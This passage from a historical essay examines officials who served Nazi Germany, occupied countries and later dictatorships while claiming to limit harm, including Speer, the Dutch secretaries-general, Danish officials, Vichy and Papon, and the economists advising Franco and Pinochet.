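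In these books and in many interviews, Speer presented himself as an artist whom Hitler had tempted with enormous commissions and who had been too absorbed in his work to ask questions. He said he should have known about the murder of the Jews and accepted guilt for having looked away, but insisted that he had not known. Readers were used to former Nazis who admitted nothing, so a man who accused himself seemed likely to be telling the truth about the rest.

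Speer was also useful to his readers, because if a minister who saw Hitler constantly had not known, nobody could expect an ordinary German to have known. Ritz, in *About a German success story*, links Speer's popularity to this need for exoneration. Historians were also slow to check his claims. Gitta Sereny's 1995 biography and Fest's 1999 biography relied heavily on conversations with him, and Seelow complains that both biographies largely ignored the archives.

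### The evidence against him

The first serious damage to Speer's account of himself came from his own office's records. His friend and subordinate Rudolf Wolters had kept a chronicle of the office's work during the war. In 1964 Wolters retyped it, leaving out passages that could harm Speer, including entries on the eviction of Jews from their homes in Berlin. Speer gave the edited version to the German Federal Archives in 1969. He knew about the cuts by early 1970 but did not tell the archive. The two men later fell out, partly because Wolters disliked Speer's public repentance, and in 1980 Wolters showed the original to a doctoral student, Matthias Schmidt. Schmidt published his findings in *Albert Speer: The End of a Myth* (1982), soon after Speer's death.

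The missing entries concerned Speer's work as an architect, the part of his career that sounds most innocent. Rebuilding Berlin meant demolishing thousands of flats. To rehouse the people who lived there, Speer's office took over the flats of Jewish tenants, who had to crowd into rooms with other Jewish families. The deportations that began in October 1941 emptied more flats for his office to distribute. According to *Der entsiedelte Jude*, Willems's study of this housing policy, the Germans deported more than 50,500 Berlin Jews to ghettos and extermination camps, and few survived. In an interview with Runge (2005), *»Speer war Initiator von Deportationen«*, Willems called Speer an initiator of deportations. The regime would have deported Berlin's Jews without him, so he cannot have caused all of these deportations, but his office had its own reason to want the Jewish tenants gone and helped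 decide who lost a home first.

A project on Berlin's forced housing has mapped 791 houses, according to a 2025 review in Einsicht. The review lists Speer's building office among the central institutions involved, alongside the regional finance office, the city administration and the Gestapo. Jewish and non-Jewish tenants often went on living next door to each other, so the evictions took place in front of the neighbours. It is not believable that Speer, whose office was allocating the flats, noticed less than the neighbours did.

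Speer's ministry also controlled scarce building materials, which the SS needed to expand its camps. In September 1942 Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS's economic administration, reported to Himmler that Speer had approved the enlargement of Auschwitz in full, with about 300 barracks and building work worth 13.7 million marks. Two of Speer's staff inspected the camp the following May, and he then allotted it more iron. This doesn't prove that he knew about the gas chambers, but it does prove that he dealt with Auschwitz as a minister and that the SS could not have expanded the camp so quickly without his approval.

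The main question about what Speer knew of the killing is whether he heard Himmler speak on the afternoon of 6 October 1943. Himmler told a meeting of party leaders in the occupied Polish city of Posen that the SS was killing the Jews, including the women and children. Speer had spoken at the same meeting that morning, and Himmler addressed him by name during the speech. Speer maintained that he had left before Himmler spoke. But on 23 December 1971 he wrote to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, that there was no doubt he had been present when Himmler announced that all the Jews would be killed. He asked her who would believe that he had suppressed this. The Mail & Guardian reported that the letter came to light in 2007, when about 100 letters between them went to auction in London. History News Network's *In 1971 letter Speer admitted knowing of Holocaust plan* adds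 that his denial had probably saved him from execution, though the prosecutors at Nuremberg never confronted him with the speech.

Speer's later conduct makes it less likely that the sentence in his private letter was a lapse or an old man's uncertainty about his own memory. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials* reproduces a sworn statement he gave in 1977 against people who denied the Holocaust. As evidence, Speer cited the former Nazi youth leader Baldur von Schirach, who had told him in confidence about hearing Himmler's speech at Posen, but Speer did not mention that he had been there himself.

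In his 2017 biography *Albert Speer*, Magnus Brechtken brought this evidence together and checked the memoirs against the files almost sentence by sentence. He concludes that Speer was a convinced and ambitious Nazi who knew what he was joining and later enlisted former employees to supply him with alibis. Ritz accepts the findings but thinks the book treats Speer too much as a special case, when thousands of less famous officials had made their pasts look better in the same way.

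### The "armaments miracle"

Speer never stopped wanting credit for his work as minister. German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, despite the bombing, and for decades historians attributed this to his talent for organisation. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze argued that this "miracle" was largely propaganda. Speer's statisticians measured growth from unusually poor months at the start of 1942. Much of the later increase came from factories others had already ordered, and from more steel and more forced labour.

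Aircraft are a good test because they made up a large share of arms production. In *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb used the annual audits of seven firms that represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. They found that the crucial changes behind the boom came before the war. A later version of the paper showed that investment in new capacity was especially high early in the war. Speer did not take over aircraft production until August 1944, when there was little growth left for him to take credit for.

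This research damages Speer's reputation, but it also suggests that his competence did less harm. Seelow writes that Speer prolonged the war, and with it the murders in the death camps, by raising production efficiently. If most of the increase would have happened under another minister, Speer did less to prolong the war than Seelow suggests. Speer could not easily use this in his defence, because he would have to give up the achievement he was proudest of, and it would not excuse his demands for forced labour.

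### The demolition orders of 1945

By early 1945 Speer had concluded that the war was lost. On 18 March he wrote to Hitler that the German economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and that nobody had the right to destroy factories, mines or power stations that the people would need afterwards. By Speer's account, Hitler replied that if the war was lost the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence. The next day Hitler issued what historians usually call the "Nero order", which called for the destruction of industry, utilities and food stores and put the regional party leaders in charge of it instead of Speer.

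Speer described what he did next in his testimony in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*. He toured the threatened areas, had explosives hidden or dropped down mine shafts, and supplied important plants with submachine guns for defense against demolition squads. On 29 March Hitler summoned him and demanded that he say the war was not lost. Speer refused, and Hitler gave him 24 hours to reconsider. Speer then told Hitler that he could still rely on him. Hitler gave him back control of the demolitions, and Speer used it to reissue his earlier orders protecting industry without showing them to Hitler.

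Speer also said that in February he had planned to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the bunker's ventilation, but had found a new four-metre chimney around the air intake. One witness confirmed that he had asked for gas. Even by his own account, he never made an attempt. Seelow reports that Brechtken dismisses both the gas plot and Speer's alleged refusal of the Nero order as dubious.

Brechtken's suspicion is reasonable, but some of the obstruction was probably real. Speer's lawyer produced the March letters and the orders, and the judges, who had good reason to distrust a defendant, accepted that Speer had sabotaged the demolitions. The army still blew up many bridges, and it is unclear how many factories Speer saved, because local officials, managers and army officers also wanted them to survive. Seyss-Inquart needed little persuading when Speer visited him.

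The risk Speer took is also hard to judge. He testified that Hitler had eight officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge, which made it very difficult to disobey such orders. But when his lawyer asked about his efforts to send food to the cities, he said they were "not so dangerous", because after January 1945 any reasonable measure could be carried out against official policy. State secretaries in several ministries, including one in Bormann's office, were quietly helping him.

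Speer also had not given up on the war as completely as he told the court. He testified that all the sacrifices after January 1945 had been senseless, but the historian Heinrich Schwendemann points to a second memorandum from 18 March, in which Speer urged Hitler to throw every available man into defending the Rhine and the Oder. Speer wanted to spare Germany's factories, but he was still willing to have its soldiers die in a few more weeks of stubborn resistance, which he thought might win the enemy's respect.

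In March 1945, Speer could save the factories without acting against his own interests. Arms production had practically stopped, so he was giving up nothing as armaments minister, and the Allies would soon be deciding what to do with him. He may well have cared about the German people too. But because duty and self-interest both favored saving the factories, his conduct is weak evidence of what he would have done when they conflicted.

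Speer contradicted Hitler to his face, disobeyed him repeatedly and kept his post. This makes it harder to believe that he could not have helped the forced labourers in 1942 or 1943, when he had more power and millions of them had yet to arrive. Asked why he had not resigned, he said that he had turned down three chances because he had felt a duty to stay from July 1944, but the first chance came in April, three months before he said that duty began.

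## Staying in post under occupation: the Netherlands, Denmark and France

Speer, Schacht and Schlegelberger served a government of their own country and had to explain why they had helped it. Officials in the countries that Germany conquered in 1940 could defend their service more easily, because they had not chosen the Germans and somebody had to distribute the food and run the hospitals. Many also said after the war that they had protected the population from the occupier. The claim that a native administration protects people from an occupier by staying in post is called the administrative shield.

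Officials who stayed in post under occupation had a more believable claim to have prevented worse than most who made it. Hitler could replace one German state secretary with another, but an occupier cannot easily find a whole civil service that speaks the language and knows the country. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, explains that the Germans had too few people and too little money to govern western Europe directly. They put supervisory staffs on top of the existing ministries and left daily business to local officials, which gave those officials some leverage. It was also fairly predictable that anyone who replaced them would probably be a German or a local fascist.

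An occupier can leave most people alone in return for officials' help against a few, and those officials can then truthfully say that they protected most of the population. An administration that stays also gives the occupier the use of its files, its police and the public's habit of obeying it.

### The Dutch secretaries-general

In May 1937 the Dutch cabinet approved secret instructions for officials in case of invasion, which Bakker (2020) describes in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*. Article 1 required officials to stay at their posts in the interest of the population, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than the population. Article 20 forbade large-scale deportation as a punishment or to make people work elsewhere. Dutch officials therefore had a limit set in advance, as the exit premise requires. But most administrators first read the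 document after the surrender, and accounts of the period have quoted the order to stay far more often than the exception to it.

When the Dutch cabinet fled to London in May 1940, the secretaries-general, the permanent heads of the ministries, took over with orders to stay and cooperate. They wanted to keep the economy running and the Nazi party, the NSB, out of power. Karel Frederiks, who ran the interior ministry, hoped above all to preserve order and prevent the Nazis from taking over the administration, according to Kreutzmüller's *Die Erfassung der Juden im Reichskommissariat der besetzten niederländischen Gebiete*. He was willing to concede a good deal elsewhere to achieve this.

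Identity cards were an early concession. The Dutch government had rejected them in early 1940 as contrary to the country's liberal tradition. In June Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief in the Netherlands, asked for them, and the secretaries-general agreed. Frederiks gave the job to Jacobus Lentz, the head of the population registry, who had taken the earlier rejection as a personal affront. By mid-August Lentz was showing his design to security police experts in Berlin, who conceded that it was better than the German card. They pointed out that he had forgotten to provide duplicates for the registry offices, so he added them, and the German security police in the Netherlands later received copies. Frederiks argued in 1945 that the plan had wide support before the invasion.

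The measures against Jewish officials began that summer. Presser (1965), a Jewish schoolteacher who lost his own post, traces them through the minutes of the secretaries-general in *Ondergang*, his history of the persecution. On 12 August the secretaries-general discussed a man whom the Germans had rejected for a job in the pilot service because his wife was "not Aryan". They thought little could be done. The chairman preferred not to protest officially, but wanted the Germans to issue such rules in their own name.

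On 28 August Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, forbade the appointment or promotion of Jews. The secretaries-general replied that they would comply, but reluctantly, because the Netherlands had no Jewish question. A few days later they noticed they had forgotten to mention the constitution, which opened every public post to every Dutch citizen, and decided they could not cooperate with the order "in this form". Frederiks nevertheless sent it out on 30 September. His circular, which is in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*, also said that any employee who married a person of Jewish descent would be dismissed immediately.

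In October every public employee, including unpaid trainees, had to sign a declaration of descent, either form A for "Aryans" or form B for everyone else. Some signed out of concern for their colleagues. Presser mentions a Jewish official who begged a non-Jewish one to sign because a refusal would make things harder for the Jews. Fewer than ten of more than 200,000 officials refused, according to *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* in Wynia's week. The forms identified 2,535 Jews.

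On 4 November Wimmer ordered the ministries to remove their Jewish staff. The secretaries-general answered that this caused them a serious conflict of conscience, but that they would comply because it was a temporary measure to maintain public order. They had agreed on 15 November to tell the staff that they were "provisionally" relieved of their duties, but dropped the word three days later. They asked for exceptions for judges and certain professors, and the Germans refused. When Frederiks objected that the order did not cover town councillors, the Germans replied the next day that many mayors had already applied it to them.

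Unlike the Norwegian judges, the Dutch Supreme Court judges stayed in office, and they did not protest publicly when the Germans removed the court's Jewish president, Lodewijk Visser. Some of them worried that a protest would put him in more danger. A few Dutch people did object. N.H. de Graaf, an official in the social affairs ministry, had resigned in September when the Germans began to require ancestry checks for new appointments. The law professor Rudolph Cleveringa spent eight months in prison for a speech in honour of a dismissed colleague.

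The secretaries-general had a separate reason for each step: a ban on appointments hurt nobody already in post, a declaration was only a form, and a suspension might not last. No step obviously benefited the enemy "much more" than the population, so none triggered the exception in Article 1. Together, the steps sorted the whole public service into Jews and others within about three months.

### From the register to the trains

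In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart, the German governor, ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that hardly anyone refused. The Germans classified 140,001 of the 160,820 registrants as Jews. Lentz's office turned the forms into a card index and made a copy for the German agency that later selected people for transport.

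Frederiks was losing what he had stayed in office to protect. In February 1941 workers in Amsterdam went on strike after German police rounded up more than 400 Jewish men. The Germans crushed the strike, and in the following months most of the top civil servants resigned or lost their posts, and Seyss-Inquart chose pro-German successors. Frederiks opposed the appointment of Dutch Nazis to posts under him but, according to a catalogue entry for his papers, failed to prevent it. When Rauter told him in March 1942 that the Jews no longer came under the Dutch civil service and that the Germans would tolerate no more interventions on their behalf, Frederiks protested in private but stayed in office.

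Other Dutch departments went on helping the Germans. Robert Verwey, the secretary-general for social affairs, had nearly 8,000 Jewish men sent to labour camps inside the Netherlands. In early October 1942 the Germans seized the men in these camps and their families, more than 12,000 people in all, and deported almost all of them to Auschwitz within the month. The Dutch authorities had not protested when the deportations began that July.

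Frederiks did save some people. He and another secretary-general, Jan van Dam, persuaded the Germans to exempt several hundred prominent Jews from deportation, and they were housed near the town of Barneveld. The Germans eventually sent them to Theresienstadt, a ghetto north of Prague, but most survived. On the use premise, Frederiks does better than many German officials. But the Germans deported about 107,000 people from the Netherlands, and their police used a register and an identity card that his ministry had made.

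The government in exile finally clarified the rules in October 1943, when it endorsed a commentary on the 1937 instructions that expressly forbade officials to help persecute Jews. By then the Germans had already deported most of the Jews, and they deported another 16,000 after the broadcasts. After the war, Frederiks received an honourable discharge. The investigators thought that he had weakened resistance to the Germans but had also prevented much suffering by staying. They did not blame him for anything he had done about the Jews. Lentz went to prison for three years for his work on labour conscription and ration cards, but his judges also disregarded the registration of the Jews.

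### Denmark's bargain

Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts and police as well as its civil service. When German troops invaded on 9 April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours, and Germany promised in return not to interfere in the country's internal affairs. Germany dealt with Denmark through diplomats, as if it were still a sovereign state. In March 1943 the Danes held a parliamentary election, in which the Danish Nazis won about 2 per cent of the vote.

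The Danish government could bargain because Germany wanted Danish food and a quiet country that needed few troops. It could also threaten to resign, which would leave the Germans to run Denmark themselves. German officials took the threat seriously. In January 1943 Werner Best, Germany's chief representative in Copenhagen, warned Berlin that measures against the Jews would cause a constitutional crisis, according to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team. Best's warning is better evidence of influence than anything Lösener or Frederiks could offer, because it comes from the people the Danes were trying to restrain.

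The government made concessions to keep this position, which protected citizens far better than refugees and did not protect communists at all. It joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism, in 1941. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, Danish police arrested about 300 communists at German request, including members of parliament. Two months later parliament banned the party and approved the arrests retroactively, although the constitution protected both the party and the people arrested. The police held many of the prisoners at Horserød, a camp north of Copenhagen. Some escaped when the Germans took over the camp in August 1943, but the Germans later deported about 150 to the Stutthof concentration camp. Danish authorities also expelled about 20 stateless Jewish refugees to Germany during the occupation, for which a prime minister apologised in 2005.

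In August 1943 strikes and sabotage spread across Denmark. The Germans demanded that the government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused. On 29 August it resigned, and the Germans declared martial law. Ten days later Best himself proposed deporting the Jews while martial law was in force. The timing suggests that the government really had been protecting them, and that its resignation put them in danger. The Swedish foreign ministry saw the danger at once. On 31 August it authorised its envoy in Copenhagen to issue Swedish passports to Danish Jews, according to *Rescue of the Danish Jews*.

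The permanent heads of the Danish ministries stayed on without ministers, led by Nils Svenningsen of the foreign ministry. On 25 September, when rumours were already going round, Svenningsen advised Jewish leaders against people leaving in large numbers. He presumably feared that a mass flight would provoke the Germans, but it was terrible advice. As a last resort, the heads also agreed to offer that Danish authorities would intern the Jews in Denmark if the Germans dropped the deportations. If the Germans had accepted, Danish police would have had to gather the Jews in one place, as the labour camps had done in the Netherlands.

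Georg Duckwitz, the shipping expert at the German legation, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1932, leaked the plan to round up Denmark's Jews. Best told him about it in September, and he flew to Berlin to try to stop it. He then went to Stockholm, where he discussed a refuge for the Jews with the Swedish prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, as *Help from Outside Denmark* recounts. On 28 September he told leading Danish Social Democrats that the raid would take place within days, and they told the Jewish community. The next morning Marcus Melchior, the acting chief rabbi, told his congregation to hide and to warn others, according to the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous.

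German police went door to door on the night of 1 October but found fewer than 300 people. On 2 October Sweden announced that it would take in all Danish Jews. That month some 7,200 Jews and 700 of their non-Jewish relatives crossed to Sweden with help from Danish police and fishermen, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Danes Help Jews Escape to Neutral Sweden*. The Germans deported 470 people to Theresienstadt, of whom 423 were still alive when the Swedish "White Buses" collected them in April 1945, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

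Duckwitz could warn the Danes only because he had a post in the German legation, so his case supports staying in post. Like Oster, he used his position to tell the other side when the Germans would strike, but the people he warned believed him and had somewhere to go. Best's part is harder to judge because he proposed the deportation and then told a man who was likely to leak it. He may have wanted Denmark free of Jews without a bloody hunt that would ruin his relations with the Danes.

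The Danish officials who stayed in post did more good after the deportations. They kept asking the Germans about the deportees and arranged parcels for them. In November, Best and Eichmann agreed that the Danish prisoners would remain in Theresienstadt, from which many other prisoners were sent to Auschwitz.

### Vichy and the shield

France signed an armistice in June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south, and kept some authority over the German-occupied north. As the Germans retreated in August 1944, Pétain told the French that Charles de Gaulle had raised the sword while he himself had held the shield. He used the same defence at his trial the next year, and Robert Aron's 1954 history of Vichy kept it in circulation for years.

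The American historian Robert Paxton attacked the claim that Vichy had shielded the French in *Vichy France* (1972). French archives were still largely closed, so he worked mainly from captured German documents. They showed that Vichy had repeatedly asked for closer collaboration, while Hitler took little interest. Pétain's government wanted to remake France and used the defeat as its chance. Paxton also compared France with countries under direct German control and concluded that the French had been no better fed and had given up no less to the Germans.

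The Germans did not order Vichy's anti-Jewish law of October 1940, which applied to French-born Jews as well as foreigners. Vichy wrote it by choice, so its officials could not say, as Lösener could, that they had narrowed a law other people wanted. When the Germans began to confiscate Jewish businesses, Vichy set up its own agency for Jewish affairs, largely to keep the proceeds in French hands.

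In July 1942 the Germans wanted to deport 40,000 Jews from France but had only about 7,400 police there, while some 100,000 French police were available. Karl Oberg, the SS and police chief, offered the French police more independence in the occupied zone if they helped with the arrests. Pétain, his chief minister Pierre Laval and the police chief René Bousquet agreed, on condition that only foreign and stateless Jews were arrested. The cabinet minutes of 3 July distinguish French Jews from "the rubbish sent here by the Germans themselves". Later that month French police arrested almost 13,000 people in and around Paris, including children who were French citizens. In August Vichy handed over more than 10,000 from the unoccupied zone, where there were no German troops to force it to.

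Church leaders protested, the United States put pressure on Vichy, and in September Laval told the Germans that the mass arrests would have to stop. Eichmann's men had thirty trains ready for October but could not use any, because the German police chiefs in France did not want to lose French help against the resistance. In August 1943 Pétain also refused to strip recent Jewish immigrants of their citizenship. Vichy therefore did have influence, which also counts against it, because it could have tried to stop the trains in July instead of waiting until September.

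### The dispute over the French survivors

About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, a much larger share than in the Netherlands. Some writers, notably the historian Alain Michel in 2012, have credited this partly to Vichy's policy of handing over foreign Jews to protect Jews who were French citizens. The figures give this view some support. About 24,500 of the 80,000 dead were French citizens. If citizens made up roughly half of the 320,000 Jews in France, about 15 per cent of citizens died, compared with about 35 per cent of non-citizens.

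Belgium offers a test of Vichy's claim to have protected French Jews, because the Belgian government had gone into exile and could not make a deal with the Germans. The German military administration there still exempted the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship from deportation until September 1943, to avoid unrest. This was much the same protection that Vichy claimed to have won. Of the other Jews in Belgium, about 40 per cent died, not much more than the 35 per cent in France. On this comparison, Vichy may have gained something for its citizens, but the Germans might have spared them for a while anyway.

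Griffioen and Zeller conclude that the Germans deported significantly more Jews from France with Vichy's help than they could have alone. At least 61 per cent of the victims either fell into German hands through the regular French police or died in French internment camps. Michel's defenders can reply that without Vichy, Germany might have imposed a regime like the Dutch one, and nobody can rule this out. But the protests of 1942 did much to end Vichy's cooperation, and the people who hid Jews were not acting on Vichy's orders. Serge Klarsfeld, the lawyer and historian who documented the deportations from France, has long given much of the credit to the churches and the public.

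### Maurice Papon

Maurice Papon was a middle-ranking Vichy official. From 1942 to 1944 he was secretary-general of the prefecture in Bordeaux, where his responsibilities included the office for Jewish affairs. Trains took about 1,600 Jews from the region to Drancy, the transit camp outside Paris. After the war he became head of the Paris police and then budget minister. In 1981 a newspaper published documents he had signed, but his trial did not begin until October 1997, when he was 87.

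Papon said he had stayed at the request of the Resistance, carried out orders he could not change, and got names taken off the lists. Paxton testified about how Vichy had worked. In April 1998 the jury convicted Papon of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in arrests and detentions, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The jury acquitted him of complicity in murder, so it did not treat signing transport papers as proof that he had knowingly helped to kill the passengers. The Ministries judges had been harder on Weizsäcker, whose office had raised no objection to sending 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz.

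Papon wanted the state to pay the damages he owed to the victims' families, and in April 2002 France's highest administrative court ordered it to pay half. The judges found the state at fault for ordering its officials to carry out anti-Jewish measures. But they found that Papon had accepted direct control of the Jewish affairs office when his job did not require it, and had acted before his superiors told him to. He had also made sure that children taken in by foster families after their parents were deported did not escape the convoys. These findings seriously weaken the claim that he stayed to limit the harm, because a reluctant official could have done his job without doing any of these things.

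### Why the death rates differed

The table compares the four countries. The figures for the Netherlands, Belgium and France come from Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*. The last column shows the share of each country's Jews who fell into German hands through its regular police. The French figure is a rough calculation and includes deaths in French camps.

| Country | Jews | Deaths | Share who died | Share taken through native police |
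|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | 19% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% | 7% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% | 15% |
| Denmark | about 7,700 | about 120 or fewer | under 2% | almost none |

The type of occupation explains part of the pattern. Committed Nazis and the SS dominated the civilian regime in the Netherlands, while the generals who ran Belgium and occupied France cared more about the war. The Dutch administration also lost control of its police, which Rauter had reorganised under his own command. Historians usually give this much weight, although it does not explain why survival varied so much inside the Netherlands.

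The size of a country's Jewish population alone explains little about its death rate, since France had the most Jews and a fairly low death rate. Denmark's small community could escape by boat in a few weeks, which the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands could not have done. Norway also had a small community, of about 2,100 Jews, and a long border with Sweden, but more than a third of them died. Norwegian police arrested many of them in the autumn of 1942, before most had a chance to flee.

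The Netherlands had almost no forest and no friendly border. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that this decided how many Jews survived, because 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labour in Germany. Croes answers that better terrain could still have saved Jews who found no hiding place. Timing probably mattered more, because the networks that hid those men grew up only after the strikes of spring 1943, when the Germans had already deported most of the Jews. In Belgium such networks appeared about eight months earlier. When the Germans tried to round up the Danish Jews in October 1943, many people could see that Germany was losing the war.

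Differences in police cooperation do not consistently match differences in death rates either. French police were responsible for a much larger share of the victims than Dutch police were, but a smaller share of Jews died in France. The comparison between the Netherlands and Belgium is clearer. The share of the Jewish population taken by Dutch police was 12 percentage points higher than the share taken by Belgian police, which is about a third of the gap between the two countries' death rates.

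### What the local figures show

Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes compared Jewish survival across 306 Dutch municipalities by matching wartime lists of Jewish inhabitants against a register of the dead. In Enschede, 52 per cent of 1,264 Jews survived, compared with 19 per cent of 260 in Winterswijk, about 30 kilometres away, and 12 per cent in Winschoten. Enschede's Jewish council had encouraged people to hide, and a Protestant minister, Leendert Overduin, ran a network that found them hiding places.

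Croes argues that registration cannot explain these differences, because officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere. He is right about the differences, but a good register could still have raised the danger in every town, and a comparison between towns would not detect that. He thinks the German security police mattered more. With Dutch helpers, they caught at least 12,000 Jews in hiding, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch figure is too high, because it probably includes people the police punished for other offences, such as breaking the curfew.

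The Germans had replaced many Dutch mayors with Nazis or sympathisers, and mayors who stayed often said that they had done so to prevent this. Croes and Tammes also tested, roughly, whether such replacements made things worse for Jews. Among the 47 towns with at least 100 Jews, survival rates did not differ significantly between those with pro-German mayors and the rest. With so few towns, the test could have missed a modest effect, and the Germans did not choose which mayors to replace at random. But if ordinary mayors had been shielding many Jews, survival should have been noticeably higher in their towns. By 1942 most of them probably either had little power to protect Jews or did not use what they had.

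In *The Cost of State-Building* (2025), the economist Leander Heldring studied a related problem in Germany itself, where local officials kept track of Jewish residents, prepared deportation lists and organised transport to the station. He compared towns on either side of Prussia's old borders. Prussia had built a stronger bureaucracy before it unified Germany in 1871, and its former towns were still better at building roads, collecting rubbish and raising taxes. They also deported 36 per cent more Jews than similar towns nearby, after adjusting for how many Jews lived there in 1939.

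Greater antisemitism in Prussian towns does not seem to explain why they lost more of their Jews. Heldring found no sign of it in 744 attacks and other incidents before 1933, which party thugs had carried out without help from the town hall. He also compared stops on the same deportation train, with the same route and guards, and again the Prussian stops lost more of their Jews. Although he compared towns, not individual officials, his result is the best available evidence that competence increased the number of victims, as in the invented example of the official who draws up a better deportation list.

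The same Prussian towns were also better at getting help to the unemployed, so the Dutch or Danish civil service should not necessarily have been less efficient before the war. The effect of good administration also varied from place to place. Heldring found it mainly in towns that had voted more heavily for the Nazis, had more hierarchical offices, or were overseen by a district administrator who had been especially eager to deport Jews before Berlin gave the order.

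## Economists who claimed to liberalise dictatorships: Spain, Chile and Russia

The efficient Prussian towns that Heldring studied did more harm because they were also efficient at deporting people. An economist who serves a dictator can reply that his work is different, because low inflation and plentiful jobs are good for people whoever governs them. Some economists also claimed that their work would eventually end the dictatorship.

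These economists argued that if experts persuaded the ruler to free prices, trade and private business, the economy would grow. Growth and markets would then produce many people who did not depend on the state for a living. In time these people would want a say in government and be strong enough to get it. The American economist Milton Friedman supplied the theory in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he wrote that competitive capitalism promotes political freedom because it separates economic power from political power.

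An economist who claims to liberalise a dictatorship must wait longer for results than an official who claims to have prevented worse. He may not get a single prisoner released for twenty years, because the benefit comes at the end. If the economy grows but freedom never follows, he has only made a dictatorship richer. Franco's Spain and Pinochet's Chile were ordinary dictatorships in Arendt's sense, so an economist there could work for years without handling anything like Eichmann's letters.

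### Franco's technocrats

After winning the Spanish Civil War in 1939, General Francisco Franco tried to make the country self-sufficient. Chislett (2025), in *Fifty years after Franco*, estimates that up to 200,000 people, and possibly three times as many, had died of hunger and related diseases by 1945. In 1957 Franco appointed Mariano Navarro Rubio finance minister and Alberto Ullastres commerce minister. Laureano López Rodó, a professor of administrative law, had joined the central government office the year before. Spaniards came to call the three men and their colleagues the technocrats.

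According to the bank BBVA's company history, the regime's economists began by replacing several exchange rates with a single one, raising interest rates and taking Spain into the International Monetary Fund. These measures were not enough, and in 1959 the economists introduced the Stabilisation Plan, which began to open the country to markets and foreign investment. From 1961 to 1973 the economy grew by an average of 7.5 per cent a year.

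The plan probably deserves much of the credit. Prados de la Escosura, Rosés and Sanz-Villarroya (2012) used an index of how badly policy distorted the Spanish economy, and concluded that income per head in 1975 would have been significantly lower without the reforms. But they were comparing the plan with Franco's earlier policies, which had been terrible. The technocrats were largely repairing damage that their own regime had done. Spanish income per head was 67 per cent of the Western European level in 1935 and did not return to that percentage until 1972, according to *Truths and lies of the Francoist economy*, an opinion article in Ara.

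López Rodó's plans under Franco suggest that he was not patiently waiting for democracy, although later writers often credit him with saying that Spain would be ready for it once income per head reached 2,000 dollars. Hofmann (2023), in *Autoritarismo administrativo, sociedad desmovilizada*, traces to him the strategy of remaking Franco's regime as a dictatorship that justified itself by economic development. In the 1960s the technocrats and their rivals in the official party both hoped that prosperity would keep the regime going after Franco died. Franco seems to have been confident too. Chislett quotes him telling an American visitor that the Spanish middle class would prevent another civil war.

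Prosperity did not bring Spain democracy while Franco lived. The political science site Good Authority compares Spanish income with the country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for pure dictatorship to +10 for pure democracy. Income rose steadily while the score stayed flat, and the two moved together only for a few years after 1975. In September 1975, sixteen years after the Stabilisation Plan, the regime shot five men despite protests across Europe. Franco died that November, and Spain held free elections in 1977.

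Growth may still have made the change easier when it came. Jiménez Redondo (2010), in *Liberalización versus democracia*, describes a "modernisation trap", in which a dictatorship that relies on growth for its legitimacy changes society so much that people eventually demand political change. In an earlier article, Jiménez Redondo (2007) argued that such reforms can help channel a transition if other forces join in. He contrasted Spain with Portugal, where the dictatorship's last attempt at reform failed and a military coup overthrew the regime in 1974.

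Growth could well have helped Franco to stay in power until he died and helped democracy afterwards. That would be a good defence of the Stabilisation Plan, but it does little to show that the technocrats restrained Franco, because many of them had been trying to avoid the democracy that followed.

### Chile's shock and collapse

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, an elected socialist, and General Augusto Pinochet took power. Since the 1950s an American aid programme had paid for Chileans to study economics at the University of Chicago. Several of these "Chicago Boys" had spent the first half of 1973 writing an economic programme, nicknamed "The Brick" for its weight. The Nation's *The United States Didn’t Just Help Topple Allende*, a hostile article about a documentary on the group, says that the officers were reluctant to move against Allende until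 they had an economic plan. If so, some of these economists, like Schacht, had helped bring to power the regime they served.

Chile's generals used the economists only as advisers at first. But inflation was still 369 per cent in 1974, and in March 1975 Friedman came to Santiago and told Pinochet to cut every item in the budget by a quarter. Edwards explains the arithmetic behind this advice in *Milton Friedman’s 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*. The government was printing money to cover a deficit of 10 per cent of national income, but the public held money worth only about 3 per cent of national income. Covering the deficit this way required prices to rise by roughly 330 per cent a year. Friedman warned of high unemployment but expected the worst to last only months.

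For *Milton Friedman in Chile*, Edwards and Montes (2022) interviewed people who had worked on the programme and found that they were already designing it before Friedman arrived. The finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced it on 24 April. Output fell by about 13 per cent that year, and by December 18.7 per cent of workers in Santiago were unemployed. By 1977 inflation was down to 84 per cent and the economy was growing at almost 10 per cent a year. The government sold most of the banks and more than 500 state firms, and cut nearly all import tariffs to 10 per cent.

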